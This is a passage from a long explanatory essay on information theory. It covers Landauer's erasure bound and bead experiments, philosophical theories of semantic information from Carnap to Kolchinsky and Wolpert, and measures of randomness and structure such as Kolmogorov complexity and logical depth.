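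The bound depends on the memory's Shannon entropy, not just its number of cells. If a cell holds 0 nine times in ten, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and an ideal eraser needs only 0.33 kT on average to reset it. An eraser built for equally likely digits would still use kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proved in 2017 that, for a complete reset, designing for the wrong probabilities wastes kT times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the assumed probabilities to the true ones. This waste is the physical counterpart of the extra digits a receiver uses when coding with a wrong model.

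The bound is far below the energy ordinary machines use. Resetting the 21,000 bits of a typed page would take at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at room temperature. Tribus and McIrvine estimated that typing the page on an electric typewriter took 30,000 joules, or about 1.4 joules per bit.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can now approach the bound with microscopic beads in water. Water molecules constantly jostle the beads, which makes energies of about kT measurable. In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues built a version of the demon. A camera tracked a particle on a staircase of electrical potential, and whenever a random kick carried the particle up a step, the apparatus raised a barrier behind it. The particle climbed, gaining more energy than the field supplied. The researchers calculated that the apparatus converted about 28% of the information it collected into usable energy.

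In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat released by erasing one bit. They stored the bit as the position of a glass bead in one of two neighbouring laser traps, and erased it by pushing the bead into the same trap wherever it had started. The average heat released fell as the process got slower and levelled off near kT ln 2. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer made a more precise measurement with a bead whose traps were simulated by rapid electrical feedback. They extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure and obtained 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, against a prediction of 0.69 kT. A similar manipulation that left both states possible took almost no work, so erasure requires work because it reduces the number of possible states.

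In a later, more direct test of the formula, Gavrilov, Bechhoefer and Raphaël Chétrite (2017) measured the work needed to erase a fraction of a bit. The minimum followed the curve −Σ p ln p for two states. The beads were not in full equilibrium, since each stayed in one trap instead of moving freely between the two. Shannon's formula therefore gives the right minimum work here for a system that Clausius's definition does not cover.

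In 2025 Stefan Aimet and colleagues extended the test from single particles to a quantum system with many interacting parts. They used clouds of ultracold atoms to imitate a quantum field, suddenly changed the conditions, and tracked the flow of entropy and energy between one part of the field and the rest. The results agreed with the theoretical calculation, in which part of the entropy produced is the mutual information that builds up between the two parts. The experiment tested a general form of Landauer's balance that applies to any system and its environment, and did not involve resetting a memory.

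### Norton's objections

The philosopher of science John Norton has argued for more than twenty years that Landauer's principle is weaker than it looks. With John Earman, he posed a dilemma for using it to rule out Maxwell's demon. If the demon obeys the second law, it must fail, and Landauer's principle adds nothing. If the demon need not obey that law, a bound on erasure derived from the law can't rule it out.

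Bennett replied in 2003 that Landauer's principle is, in a sense, a restatement of the second law, but that it still explains which step in the cycle must release heat, a step Brillouin had misidentified. Both points seem right, but the principle gives someone who doubts the second law no independent reason to accept it.

Norton also objects to how Landauer's argument assigns entropy to the memory. The argument pools the cells that hold 0 with those that hold 1 and gives the pooled set an extra k ln 2 of entropy. Norton regards this as illegitimate because a cell that holds a record is definitely in one state or the other, even if nobody knows which. A molecule trapped on the left side of the box is physically different from one that can move through all of it, and only the second has the entropy of the whole box.

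James Ladyman and colleagues answered in 2007 with an argument that does not first assign the memory an entropy. If a device could reset a random bit for less than kT ln 2 of work on average, it could be connected to Szilard's engine, which gains kT ln 2 of work per cycle and leaves one random bit behind. Together they would turn heat into work indefinitely. The bound therefore follows if no device can do this on average, even though a single cycle may sometimes succeed by luck. Norton replies that the argument assumes this statistical form of the second law, as well as idealised machines that can perform every other step without dissipation.

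Norton objects most strongly to that last assumption. At the scale of single molecules, thermal fluctuations can undo any step, so a step must create entropy to be likely to finish. Norton calculates that odds of 20 to 1 that a step will finish require about k ln 20, or 3k, of entropy. This is more than four times Landauer's k ln 2, and it applies whether or not the step erases anything. A full cycle of Szilard's engine has several such steps. If he is right, the reversible operations in Landauer's and Bennett's arguments are impossible at the scale where the arguments apply.

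The bead experiments do not refute this, because they measure only the heat or work exchanged with the bead. They leave out the lasers, cameras and computers that move the traps, which use vastly more energy. Defenders of the bound can answer that one large apparatus might in principle drive a great many beads in step, making its energy use per bit negligible. Landauer's bound would then be the minimum that no improvement in the apparatus could remove. Nobody has built a device that demonstrates this, and the experiments so far establish the bound for the memory itself, not for a complete machine that stores and erases bits.

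## Information and meaning

If a will and a shopping list are equally probable, they take the same number of digits to send over a telegraph line, and an ideal eraser gives off the same heat when it clears either one. Shannon accepted that messages often have meaning because they refer to things in the world, but he called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since the line has to carry whatever the source selects, sensible or not.

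Suppose a shipping company's code book has 1,024 entries that head office considers equally likely. One entry stands for "the ship is sinking". Another is a nonsense phrase, "purple ladder seldom of", which operators send to test the line. Each carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. If the company swapped these two entries in every copy of the book, two code numbers would change their meaning, but every quantity in Shannon's theory would stay the same.

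Warren Weaver, a mathematician who explained Shannon's theory to general readers, imagined a source that chooses between the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes" (*Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, 1949). One binary digit is enough to send either message, with 0 for the Bible and 1 for "Yes", but only because the receiver already has a copy of the Bible.

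Weaver divided the problem of communication into three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols are transmitted. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C, the problem of effectiveness, is whether the meaning affects the receiver's conduct as the sender wanted. In the sinking ship example, head office must receive the right code number (A), understand which ship is in trouble (B) and send help (C).

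Shannon's theory concerns how accurately symbols are transmitted, but Weaver thought it also applied to whether they convey the intended meaning and affect conduct as intended. He was clearly right that errors in the symbols limit what anyone can understand or do. He also claimed, more boldly, that a theory of transmission is, to a significant degree, a theory of meaning and effect. He supported this with analogies, such as "semantic noise" that distorts meaning and an audience whose capacity a speaker can exceed, but gave no way to calculate the noise or the capacity.

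### Measuring what a sentence rules out

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel calculated how informative a sentence is, starting from the idea that a sentence is informative to the extent that it rules out ways the world could be. They illustrated this with a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so there are 64 possible results.

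A census of one person, Kim, is enough to show the method. The language has two basic sentences, "Kim is male" and "Kim is young", and the words "not", "and" and "or". Kim must be a young man, an old man, a young woman or an old woman, and each of these four states gets a probability of 1/4. The content of a sentence is the set of states that it rules out. If m is the total probability of the states that remain, Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure the amount of information in two ways:

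cont = 1 − m and inf = log₂(1/m).

| Sentence | States left | m | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim is male or not male | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kim is male or young | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| Kim is male | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kim is male and young | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| Kim is male and not male | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The formula for inf is the same as the one for surprisal, but it uses the probability that the sentence is true, not the probability that someone sends it. A telegram that reads "the sun rose this morning" has a high surprisal because hardly anyone sends one, but the receiver learns almost nothing about the sun from it.

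The theory also distinguishes sentences that carry equal amounts of information. "Kim is male" and "Kim is young" both have an inf of 1 bit, but they have different contents because they rule out different states. If the shipping company swaps two entries in its code book, the contents of those two code numbers change, even though the amounts may not.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept two measures, cont and inf, because they found that no single measure satisfied all their intuitions. "Kim is young" has a cont of 1/2 by itself but adds only 1/4 after "Kim is male", because both sentences rule out an old woman. Its inf is 1 bit in both cases, which seems right for two unrelated facts. But inf can give two sentences more bits together than the sum of their separate amounts, which seems odd. With 64 equally likely possibilities, two sentences that each leave 32 carry 1 bit apiece. If only one possibility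 is common to both, the two together carry 6 bits, because the second sentence has a probability of only 1/32 once the receiver knows the first.

These amounts depend on the probabilities given to the states, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel warned that giving every state the same probability makes it impossible to learn from experience. In the three-person census, a receiver who does this and finds that the first two people are young still gives the third a 1/2 probability of being young. The rule used earlier for an unfamiliar coin would give 3/4, and "the third person is young" would then carry 0.415 bits instead of 1. So semantic information, like surprisal, requires a model of the world before the first message arrives.

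The theory also assumes an ideal receiver with perfect memory and complete knowledge of logic, for whom logical truths carry no information. Its languages are much simpler than ordinary written language. They have a finite number of individuals and simple properties, and can't express quantities such as length or mass.

### Must information be true?

The last row of the table has troubled philosophers most. "Kim is male and not male" rules out every state, so it has the largest possible cont and an infinite inf. Changing the formulas would not help much, because the result follows from the seemingly harmless requirement that a sentence contains at least as much information as any sentence it implies. A contradiction implies every sentence, so it must contain at least as much information as any other. For example, if Kim is male, then Kim is male or young, and if Kim is also not male, Kim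 must be young. The same argument works for "Kim is old" or any other sentence.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that, in their theory, a contradiction carries the most information. They did not require information to be true, and said of a contradiction that "it is too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2004 that they should have required truth. He defined semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful, so a contradiction contains none.

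The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) sets out Floridi's measure. It starts from the distance θ between a statement and the situation it describes. An exactly accurate statement has θ = 0. True statements have a larger θ the more situations they would fit, up to 1 for a statement that is true whatever happens. False statements have a negative θ, down to −1 for a contradiction. The degree of informativeness is

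1 − θ²,

which is 1 for the exact statement and 0 at both extremes. A true but vague statement with θ = 0.5 scores 0.75. Nothing like the source coding theorem connects these scores to the length of a message, so they are harder to test than bits.

The encyclopedia illustrates a difficulty with the example of a caterer for an event that will have exactly 200 guests. "There will be 201 guests" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement is far more useful to the caterer. Floridi can answer that a statement may be informative without being information. This saves the definition, but the caterer needs an informative statement, and a false one can be very informative.

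Several philosophers have therefore measured how close a statement is to the whole truth. These measures also avoid the paradox, but they allow false statements to carry information. Long, in *Information is intrinsically semantic but alethically neutral*, goes further and argues that information is physical and has meaning by its nature, but need not be true.

Floridi's requirement that information be true seems to fit learning better than it fits information. A message can change a reader's beliefs by the same amount whether it moves them towards the truth or away from it. But if a forged letter says that an application succeeded when it failed, we would not say that the reader has learned that it succeeded.

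### From signals to knowledge

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build an account of knowledge on Shannon's theory. He was aware of the gap he had to cross. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, quotes him as writing that the theory ignores what information signals carry in order to describe how much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

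1. An event generates information according to how improbable it was. If eight employees pick one of themselves at random for a task, the choice generates 3 bits.
2. A signal carries the amount generated minus the equivocation, the uncertainty that remains once the signal has arrived. Dretske applied this to single signals, where Shannon used averages.
3. A signal carries the information that s is F only if it carries as much information about s as s's being F generated. The information must also concern that fact and not another of equal size.
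4. The probability that s is F, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, must therefore be 1. Given the receiver's knowledge alone, it must be less than 1.
5. A person knows that s is F if the information that s is F causes the person to believe it.

Dretske set the strict requirement of certainty in step 4 because if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A should carry the information that C, just as a photocopy of a photocopy still has the original's text. This principle fails with any lower threshold. If each link is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, fourteen links will all be right less than half the time.

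D'Alfonso's *An Overview of the Mathematical Theory of Communication* reproduces an example from Dretske. One of eight employees is chosen, each with equal probability, and the employees send that person's name to their boss in a note. They secretly agree to write "Herman" if Barbara is chosen. A note with that name could therefore mean either person, so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and carries 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify who was chosen. The employees send this note a quarter of the time, so the equivocation averages 0.25 bits and the amount of information transmitted averages 2.75 bits.

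The channel is still very good by Shannon's measure. But the message "Herman" does not carry the information that Herman was chosen by Dretske's definition, even when he was, because the probability that he was chosen, given the message, is only 1/2. The message does carry the information that either Herman or Barbara was chosen. This matches ordinary judgement, since a boss who concludes from the message that it was Herman may be right but does not know it.

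Ordinary noise is a problem for the definition on which a signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal makes it certain. Suppose a channel flips one binary digit in a hundred, and 0 and 1 are sent equally often. A received 0 is then right with probability 0.99, so it does not carry the information that the sender transmitted a 0. Shannon's codes can make errors as rare as one likes, but in general they cannot eliminate them. Taken strictly, the definition implies that telephones, gauges and eyes hardly ever give anyone information.

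Dretske replied that the probabilities are relative to the conditions of the channel. A receiver may treat a gauge's correct wiring as fixed when there is no real possibility that the wiring is faulty. This makes knowledge possible again, but it requires deciding which possibilities are real, and Shannon's theory provides no way to do that. Dretske's final definition also does not use logarithms, because it requires only a conditional probability of 1.

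A second difficulty is explaining error. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, gives the example of damp grass that smoulders and smokes without fire. If smoke carries the information that there is fire only when the probability of fire given smoke is 1, then no smoke carries that information in a world where grass can smoulder this way. Under this condition, no signal can carry false information, so the theory has to explain separately how beliefs can be false.

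In 1981 Dretske used a learning period to explain how a concept can misrepresent something. While a child learns the concept of a dog, a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger it. Later a fox at dusk triggers it too, and the child misrepresents the fox as a dog. Jerry Fodor objected that a fox at dusk would also have triggered the concept during the lessons if one had appeared, so the concept only ever carried the information "dog or fox at dusk", and applying it to the fox is not a mistake.

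Dretske and others later used biological function to explain error. A frog snaps its tongue at small black spots because, in its ancestors' environment, such spots were usually flies, and catching them helped the ancestors survive. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet makes an error because the function of the response is to catch food. This explanation depends on the history of the species, which Shannon's theory leaves out.

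### Signals that move probabilities

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an account on which a signal can have content without making any state of the world certain. He took its content to be the way it changes the probabilities of the possible states. He developed the idea with signalling games, which David Lewis had introduced in 1969 to explain how conventions can arise without prior agreement.

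In a signalling game, one player sees whether it is raining or sunny and lights a red or a green lamp. The other player sees only the lamp and brings an umbrella or a sun hat. Both win if the choice suits the weather. At first they choose at random, and each success makes the same choices more likely next time. In 2009 Skyrms and three colleagues proved that, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, players who learn this way end up with a perfect code. Which colour comes to mean rain depends on chance. With more states, or unequal probabilities, the players can get stuck using one signal for several states.

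Skyrms writes the content of a signal as a list, with one entry for each state:

log₂ [p(state given signal) / p(state)].

If rain and sun are equally likely, the red lamp starts with the content (0, 0) because it changes neither probability. When it rains on three out of four occasions that the lamp is red, its content is (0.58, −1). In a perfect code the content is (1, −∞), which means "rain, not sun". The average of the entries, weighted by the new probabilities, is the belief change, which is 0.19 bits in the middle case. This average measures how much the signal changes the probabilities, but not which state it favours.

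The list also distinguishes the two entries in the shipping company's code book. Both have a surprisal of 10 bits, but "the ship is sinking" greatly raises the probability of a wreck, while the nonsense phrase raises only the probability that an operator is testing the line.

This account still has trouble explaining how a signal can be false. Some female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females, then eat the males that respond. Suppose a flash raises the probability of a mate nearby from 1% to 80%, and of a predator from 1% to 20%. The flash's informational content then has entries of 6.3 bits for the mate and 4.3 bits for the predator. Skyrms calls such a signal a half-truth. But every entry is correct, and the more often predators imitate the flash, the more it means "predator".

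Skyrms treated an ordinary statement as the special case in which a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero. Jonathan Birch objected in 2014 that those states would then never occur with the signal, so the signal could never be false.

### Shannon's probabilities as a theory of content

Isaac argues that this notion of content was available in information theory from the start. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park used a similar logarithm of a probability ratio to infer the settings of German Enigma machines from coded messages. So they cared about which settings each piece of evidence favoured, as well as how much evidence they had.

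Isaac extends Skyrms's list to all events, including natural signs. The list for smoke has a large positive entry for fire, a positive one for danger and a negative one for a thunderstorm. Signs with similar meanings, such as dark clouds and low pressure, have similar lists. In general, the list for two events together can't be calculated from their separate lists. This account therefore differs from theories in which the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts.

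As evidence, Isaac cites work by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who in 2007 counted how often words occur near one another in a large collection of text. They tried many ways of turning the counts into lists of numbers, and tested the lists on tasks such as choosing synonyms in an English examination for foreign learners. The best lists used the same log ratios as Skyrms, but with every negative entry replaced by zero. Lists that kept the negative entries did worst. Isaac attributes this to the limited amount of text, in which two words may fail to occur together by chance. That is plausible, but the experiment still supports only a version of his theory without the negative entries.

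Isaac acknowledges that such lists describe what words convey about other words, not about the world. Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino argued in 2011 that the symbols in Shannon's theory need not stand for anything outside their own set. Someone could know every correlation among the words of an unfamiliar language, group the synonyms, and still not know which word means rain.

Correlation is also symmetric. Suppose there is fire on 1% of days, smoke on 2% and both on 0.9%. Smoke then raises the probability of fire from 1% to 45%, and fire raises the probability of smoke from 2% to 90%. Each probability rises by a factor of 45, or 5.5 bits, so by this measure fire means smoke exactly as much as smoke means fire. Isaac replies that we treat smoke as the sign because it is easy to notice and fire matters to us. The reply is reasonable, but it explains the difference by the interests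 of whoever uses the sign, which the probabilities don't include.

Isaac says that smoke from damp grass does not misrepresent fire, because smoke makes fire more probable. A sign misrepresents only if the correlations have changed since it acquired its content. He leaves a theory of such changes for later work.

### Correlations that keep a system going

If meaning depends on what matters to the user of a sign, a theory of meaning needs to define what matters. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) use a system's continued existence as the criterion, defining semantic information as the part of the system's information about its environment that it needs to maintain itself.

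One measure of how well a system maintains itself is its viability, defined as its entropy with the sign reversed. A living thing has to stay within a tiny share of the states its matter could take. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power 46 million. A system with high entropy therefore has a low probability of being in one of the living arrangements.

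The method compares what happens with what would have happened if the system had known less:

1. Choose a system, an environment, the probabilities of their starting states and a length of time. Run the system and environment forward and calculate the system's viability at the end.
2. Return to the start and scramble the correlations between system and environment, leaving each as it was in other respects. Run them forward again. The loss of viability is the value of the information.
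3. Try partial scramblings, each of which merges some states of the environment so that the system can't distinguish them. Among those that leave viability unchanged, find the one that keeps the least mutual information. That remaining amount is the semantic information.

Moving rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other patches of warm sea for an hour. But birds that remember where they have hidden food would often starve if someone moved them to a different forest, because they need the information in their memories.

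Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a simple agent in a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. It can eat food that is at most one step away, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle locations the food is in. It needs to distinguish only "far left", "near" and "far right", which have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The entropy of that choice is 1.37 bits, so about 0.95 bits of what the agent knows are meaningless by this measure. In another example, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only one bit, the location of the food, makes any difference to it.

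One bit can be very valuable. If a hamburger containing a million joules of energy is equally likely to be in either of two places, and there is time to visit only one, knowing where it is adds half a million joules to the average gain. The minimum work needed to acquire the bit, kT ln 2, is negligible by comparison.

The method also accounts for error. If the agent uses its information to move away from the food, scrambling that information would improve its chances, so the information has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this as misrepresentation. Their method requires no facts about the past, unlike explanations that rely on Dretske's learning period or the frog's history.

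The researcher, however, chooses the system's boundary, the starting probabilities, the length of time and the definition of viability, and the results depend on all four. Low entropy is also an imperfect stand-in for survival. A system can have low entropy without being alive, and since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, it does not guarantee that a system remains the same kind of thing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge these problems and suggest that researchers could choose the boundary, starting probabilities and length of time that maximize semantic information.

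The more basic objection is that people care about much that has no bearing on their survival. A reader who follows the plot of a novel, or learns how far away a galaxy is, has understood something meaningful, but scrambling that knowledge would leave the reader just as likely to be alive in a year. By this measure, the letter about the application would have meaning only to the extent that its news affected the reader's survival. A researcher could replace viability with a measure of whatever the reader wants, but would then be supplying the goal from outside, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticize in earlier theories based on usefulness.

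## Randomness and structure

Someone who follows the plot of a novel has found order in it, whether or not that order helps anyone survive. Entropy does not measure this kind of order. Pure noise, such as television snow, has the highest possible entropy but contains nothing to understand. A measure of structure would have to give low scores to both noise and mere repetition.

### Three strings of a million digits

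The table compares three strings of a million binary digits. The first alternates between 0 and 1, the second is the first million binary digits of π, and the third records tosses of a fair coin. The last column gives each string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it.

| String | Entropy of digit frequencies (bits per digit) | Entropy rate (bits per digit) | Kolmogorov complexity (bits) |
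|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 0 | At most about 30, plus a constant |
| Digits of π | About 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the receiver | At most about 30, plus a larger constant |
| Coin tosses | About 1 | 1 | About 1,000,000 |

Digit frequencies do not distinguish the strings. Exactly half the digits of the alternating string are ones. In a million tosses, the number of heads typically differs from half a million by about 500, which lowers the entropy by less than a millionth of a bit per digit.

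Counting pairs of digits reveals the pattern in the alternating string. Only 01 and 10 occur, and they are equally common, so a pair has an entropy of 1 bit. The first digit provides that whole bit, so the second adds no information.

Counts of longer groups of digits have not distinguished the digits of π from random ones. *Digit Statistics of the First 22.4 Trillion Decimal Digits of Pi* (2016) reports the frequencies of all groups of up to three digits in base 10 and base 16, where three base-16 digits are equivalent to twelve binary digits. The frequencies were consistent with π being a normal number, one in which all groups of the same length are equally common in the long run. Émile Borel proved that almost all real numbers are normal, but according to *Can π generate itself?* (2026), whether π is normal was still an open question in August 2026. That paper tested the digits by using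 314 trillion of them in place of random numbers, as the coordinates of points in a square, and estimating π from the share of points that fell inside a quarter circle.

Each binary digit of π therefore carries one bit for a receiver who relies on such counts, and none for one who computes the digits. A receiver between these two thinks the string probably comes from coin tosses but assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to its being π. After ten digits that match π, the odds are about even, and after twenty the receiver is 99.9% sure that the string is π. For this receiver, the surprisals of all million digits add up to about 10 bits, which is log₂ 1,000.

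A receiver also needs enough computing power to use the rule. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same object can therefore look random to one observer and structured to another. An example is the pseudorandom sequences that short programs generate for cryptography.

### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity in the 1960s. If U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, then the complexity of a string x is

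K(x) = min {length of p : U(p) = x},

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. The definition includes no probabilities. Kolmogorov thought that Shannon's measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but did not see how to apply it to the information in a novel. In Weaver's example, one bit chooses between the King James Bible and "Yes". The shortest program that prints the Bible would need something like three million bits, if English has about one bit per letter.

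Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008) calculates how the complexity of regular strings grows with their length n. A fixed program can print the first n digits of π for any n, so only the statement of n grows. Stating n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, where the second term lets the computer recognise where the number ends. For a million digits, stating n takes about 29 bits. The same holds for the alternating string, with a simpler fixed program.

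A program can print any string by containing a copy of it, so a string's complexity is never much more than its length. Most strings have no shorter program, because there are too few short programs. At most 2ᵐ strings have programs of m bits or fewer, so the chance that a million fair coin tosses can be compressed by 20 bits or more is at most about one in a million.

A single string can be called random if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, is close to its own length. To a receiver who believes a coin is fair, a million heads in a row has the same surprisal as any other sequence of a million tosses, yet it looks suspicious. Complexity explains the suspicion, because the complexity of this sequence falls almost a million bits short of its length, and fair tosses produce a shortfall of c bits or more with a probability of at most about 2⁻ᶜ. The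 definition for infinite sequences is due to Per Martin-Löf. A sequence is random if, for some constant k, none of its opening stretches can be compressed by more than k bits. Finzi and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the sequence passing every computable statistical test, and to no gambler being able to profit from a pattern in it. By this definition π is not random, even though its digits pass the usual tests, because a short program can compute them.

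The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the computer or programming language. A program in one language can run in another if a translator is added to it, so the lengths of a string's shortest programs in the two languages differ by no more than the length of a translator. This difference hardly matters for a long string. For a string of ten digits, the choice of language can affect the length more than the digits do, since a language can be designed to give any chosen string a one-digit program.

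### Agreement with entropy on average

Kolmogorov complexity and entropy start from different places, but for simple sources they agree on average. Suppose a source produces strings with probabilities p(x) that a computer can calculate. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that

H ≤ Σ p(x) K(x) ≤ H + K(p) + c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities and c is a constant. The first inequality holds because the shortest programs form a code, and no code has an average length below the entropy. The second holds because one way to print x is to describe the source and then give x's code word in Shannon's code for it. A million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten therefore have an average complexity of about 469,000 bits, their entropy, plus a little for describing the coin.

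Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly when the source itself is complicated. A source that always sends the same string of a million random digits has an entropy of zero, but the string's complexity is about a million digits. Average complexity still exceeds entropy by no more than about the length of the shortest description of the source, because a description of this source has to include the string.

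No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. If one existed with a length of 10,000 bits, a few more lines could make it go through all strings in order of length and print the first with K above a million bits. A program of little more than 10,000 bits would then print a string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a program of any length, if a large enough number replaces the million.

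Running short programs to see which print a string can give upper limits on its complexity. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them in advance. So a short program that prints the digits of π proves that they have low complexity, but nobody can prove that a particular long string of coin tosses is incompressible.

Kolmogorov complexity correctly gives π a low score, which the frequency counts failed to do. But like entropy, it gives noise the highest score, so Bennett treats it as a measure of randomness in *Complexity in the Universe*. By this measure, the information in a genome mostly reflects evolutionary accidents that could have gone another way without preventing survival. Organised objects usually contain less information than random ones of the same length, because the need to function constrains them.

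### Logical depth

The IBM physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring an object's organisation by its logical depth, the computation needed to produce it from a short description. A fossil is deep because the only plausible account of it includes a long evolution. An old rock may not be deep, even if it took as long to form, because a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly.

The obvious definition is the running time of the shortest program. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) traces how Bennett moved from this version to more careful ones. Its weakness is that a program only a few bits longer might run far faster, so a tiny change in the string or the computer could change the depth enormously. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett gives a definition with two numbers:

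- An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits.

Each of those s bits is an ad hoc assumption. Claiming that the object arose in fewer than d steps is like claiming that a fair coin landed tails s times in a row.

The alternating string is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. The coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that copies them out is fast and no program is much shorter. The digits of π might be deep. A program that copies them out is fast but almost a million bits longer than necessary, and the known short programs have to calculate the digits, which takes longer. Bennett's own example is the second million digits, and he says their depth is unproven.

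Claims about the depth of π's digits call for caution. In 1996 a formula surprised mathematicians by giving any binary digit of π without the digits before it, as Preuss reports for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Applying the formula still takes work, but nobody can rule out a better shortcut. In any case, a modern computer finds a million digits of π in under a second, so the depth of this string is modest.

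Bennett's main argument for depth is that it cannot increase quickly. One bacterium in a flask of sterile nutrient will soon fill it with bacteria, but without that first bacterium, filling the flask would take something like the origin of life. So the first bacterium must account for nearly all the organisation. Depth behaves the same way, because copying an object hardly changes its depth, and Bennett proved that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one.

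However, proving that an object is deep takes an exponential amount of work, and proving that it is shallow is impossible in general. *Feasible Depth* develops versions of depth for simpler machines and for programs with limited running time. These versions still count trivial and random infinite sequences as shallow, but someone has to choose the limits. Any long calculation also counts toward depth, even if its result interests nobody.

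### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd tried to keep program length as the measure but apply it only to an object's regularities. They define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of those regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental.

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned this into a formal definition. A theory of a string is a set of probabilities E for the strings that might have occurred. It has a complexity K(E), the length of the program that calculates those probabilities, and an entropy H(E), which measures how much it leaves to chance. A good theory of x must pass two tests:

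1. x is typical under E, so its probability is not much below 2 to the power −H(E).
2. K(E) + H(E) is at most K(x) plus a fixed tolerance Δ, so describing x by way of the theory wastes few bits.

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories.

One theory of the coin tosses is that the string had to be exactly this one, which gives a complexity of about a million bits and an entropy of zero. Another is that all strings of a million digits were equally likely, which gives a complexity of only about 30 bits, plus a constant, and an entropy of a million bits. Complexity and entropy add up to about the same total for both, so both theories are good, and the simpler one sets the effective complexity. A theory that the coin lands heads nine times in ten is also simple, but it fails the first test because it gives the string a surprisal of about 1.74 million bits, far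 above the theory's entropy of 469,000 bits.

Effective complexity therefore gives noise a low score, as intended. The alternating string and the digits of π also score low, since effective complexity can't exceed K(x) + Δ, and K(x) is small for both. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings of every length have an effective complexity close to that length, and that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have an astronomically large logical depth.

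The result depends on the tolerance Δ. If Δ is about as large as the string is long, the theory that all strings were equally likely is good for every string, so no string is complex. The result also depends on which regularities count. Ay and colleagues imagine a scientist looking for theories of the present state of the universe who thinks it important that the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist rejects theories that leave the value to chance, and so tends to find a higher effective complexity than a scientist who regards the value as an accident.

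The philosopher James McAllister argued that effective complexity has no unique value for this reason and that Kolmogorov complexity is the better measure of information. A reply, *Effective Complexity*, accepts the problem but argues that a well-defined context could in principle fix the value. That seems right, but the value then depends partly on the context.

### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2008), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, start from what a learner could use. An observer can act only on the future, so they measure how much the past of a sequence reveals about what comes next. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of T symbols, the predictive information is the mutual information between a past of length T and a future of length T′:

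S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

For T past and T′ future tosses of a fair coin, the predictive information is T + T′ − (T + T′), or zero. For an alternating sequence that is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, every stretch has an entropy of 1 bit, so the predictive information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. That bit specifies the next digit, which determines all the later ones.

Predictive information is a property of a source, not of a single string, so its value for the digits of π depends on how the source sends them. If the source always starts from the beginning, there is no uncertainty to reduce, and the value is zero. If it starts at a random place among the first million digits, a receiver who knows π can soon work out the place and predict the rest, so the value is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. A receiver who models the digits as coin tosses gets zero.

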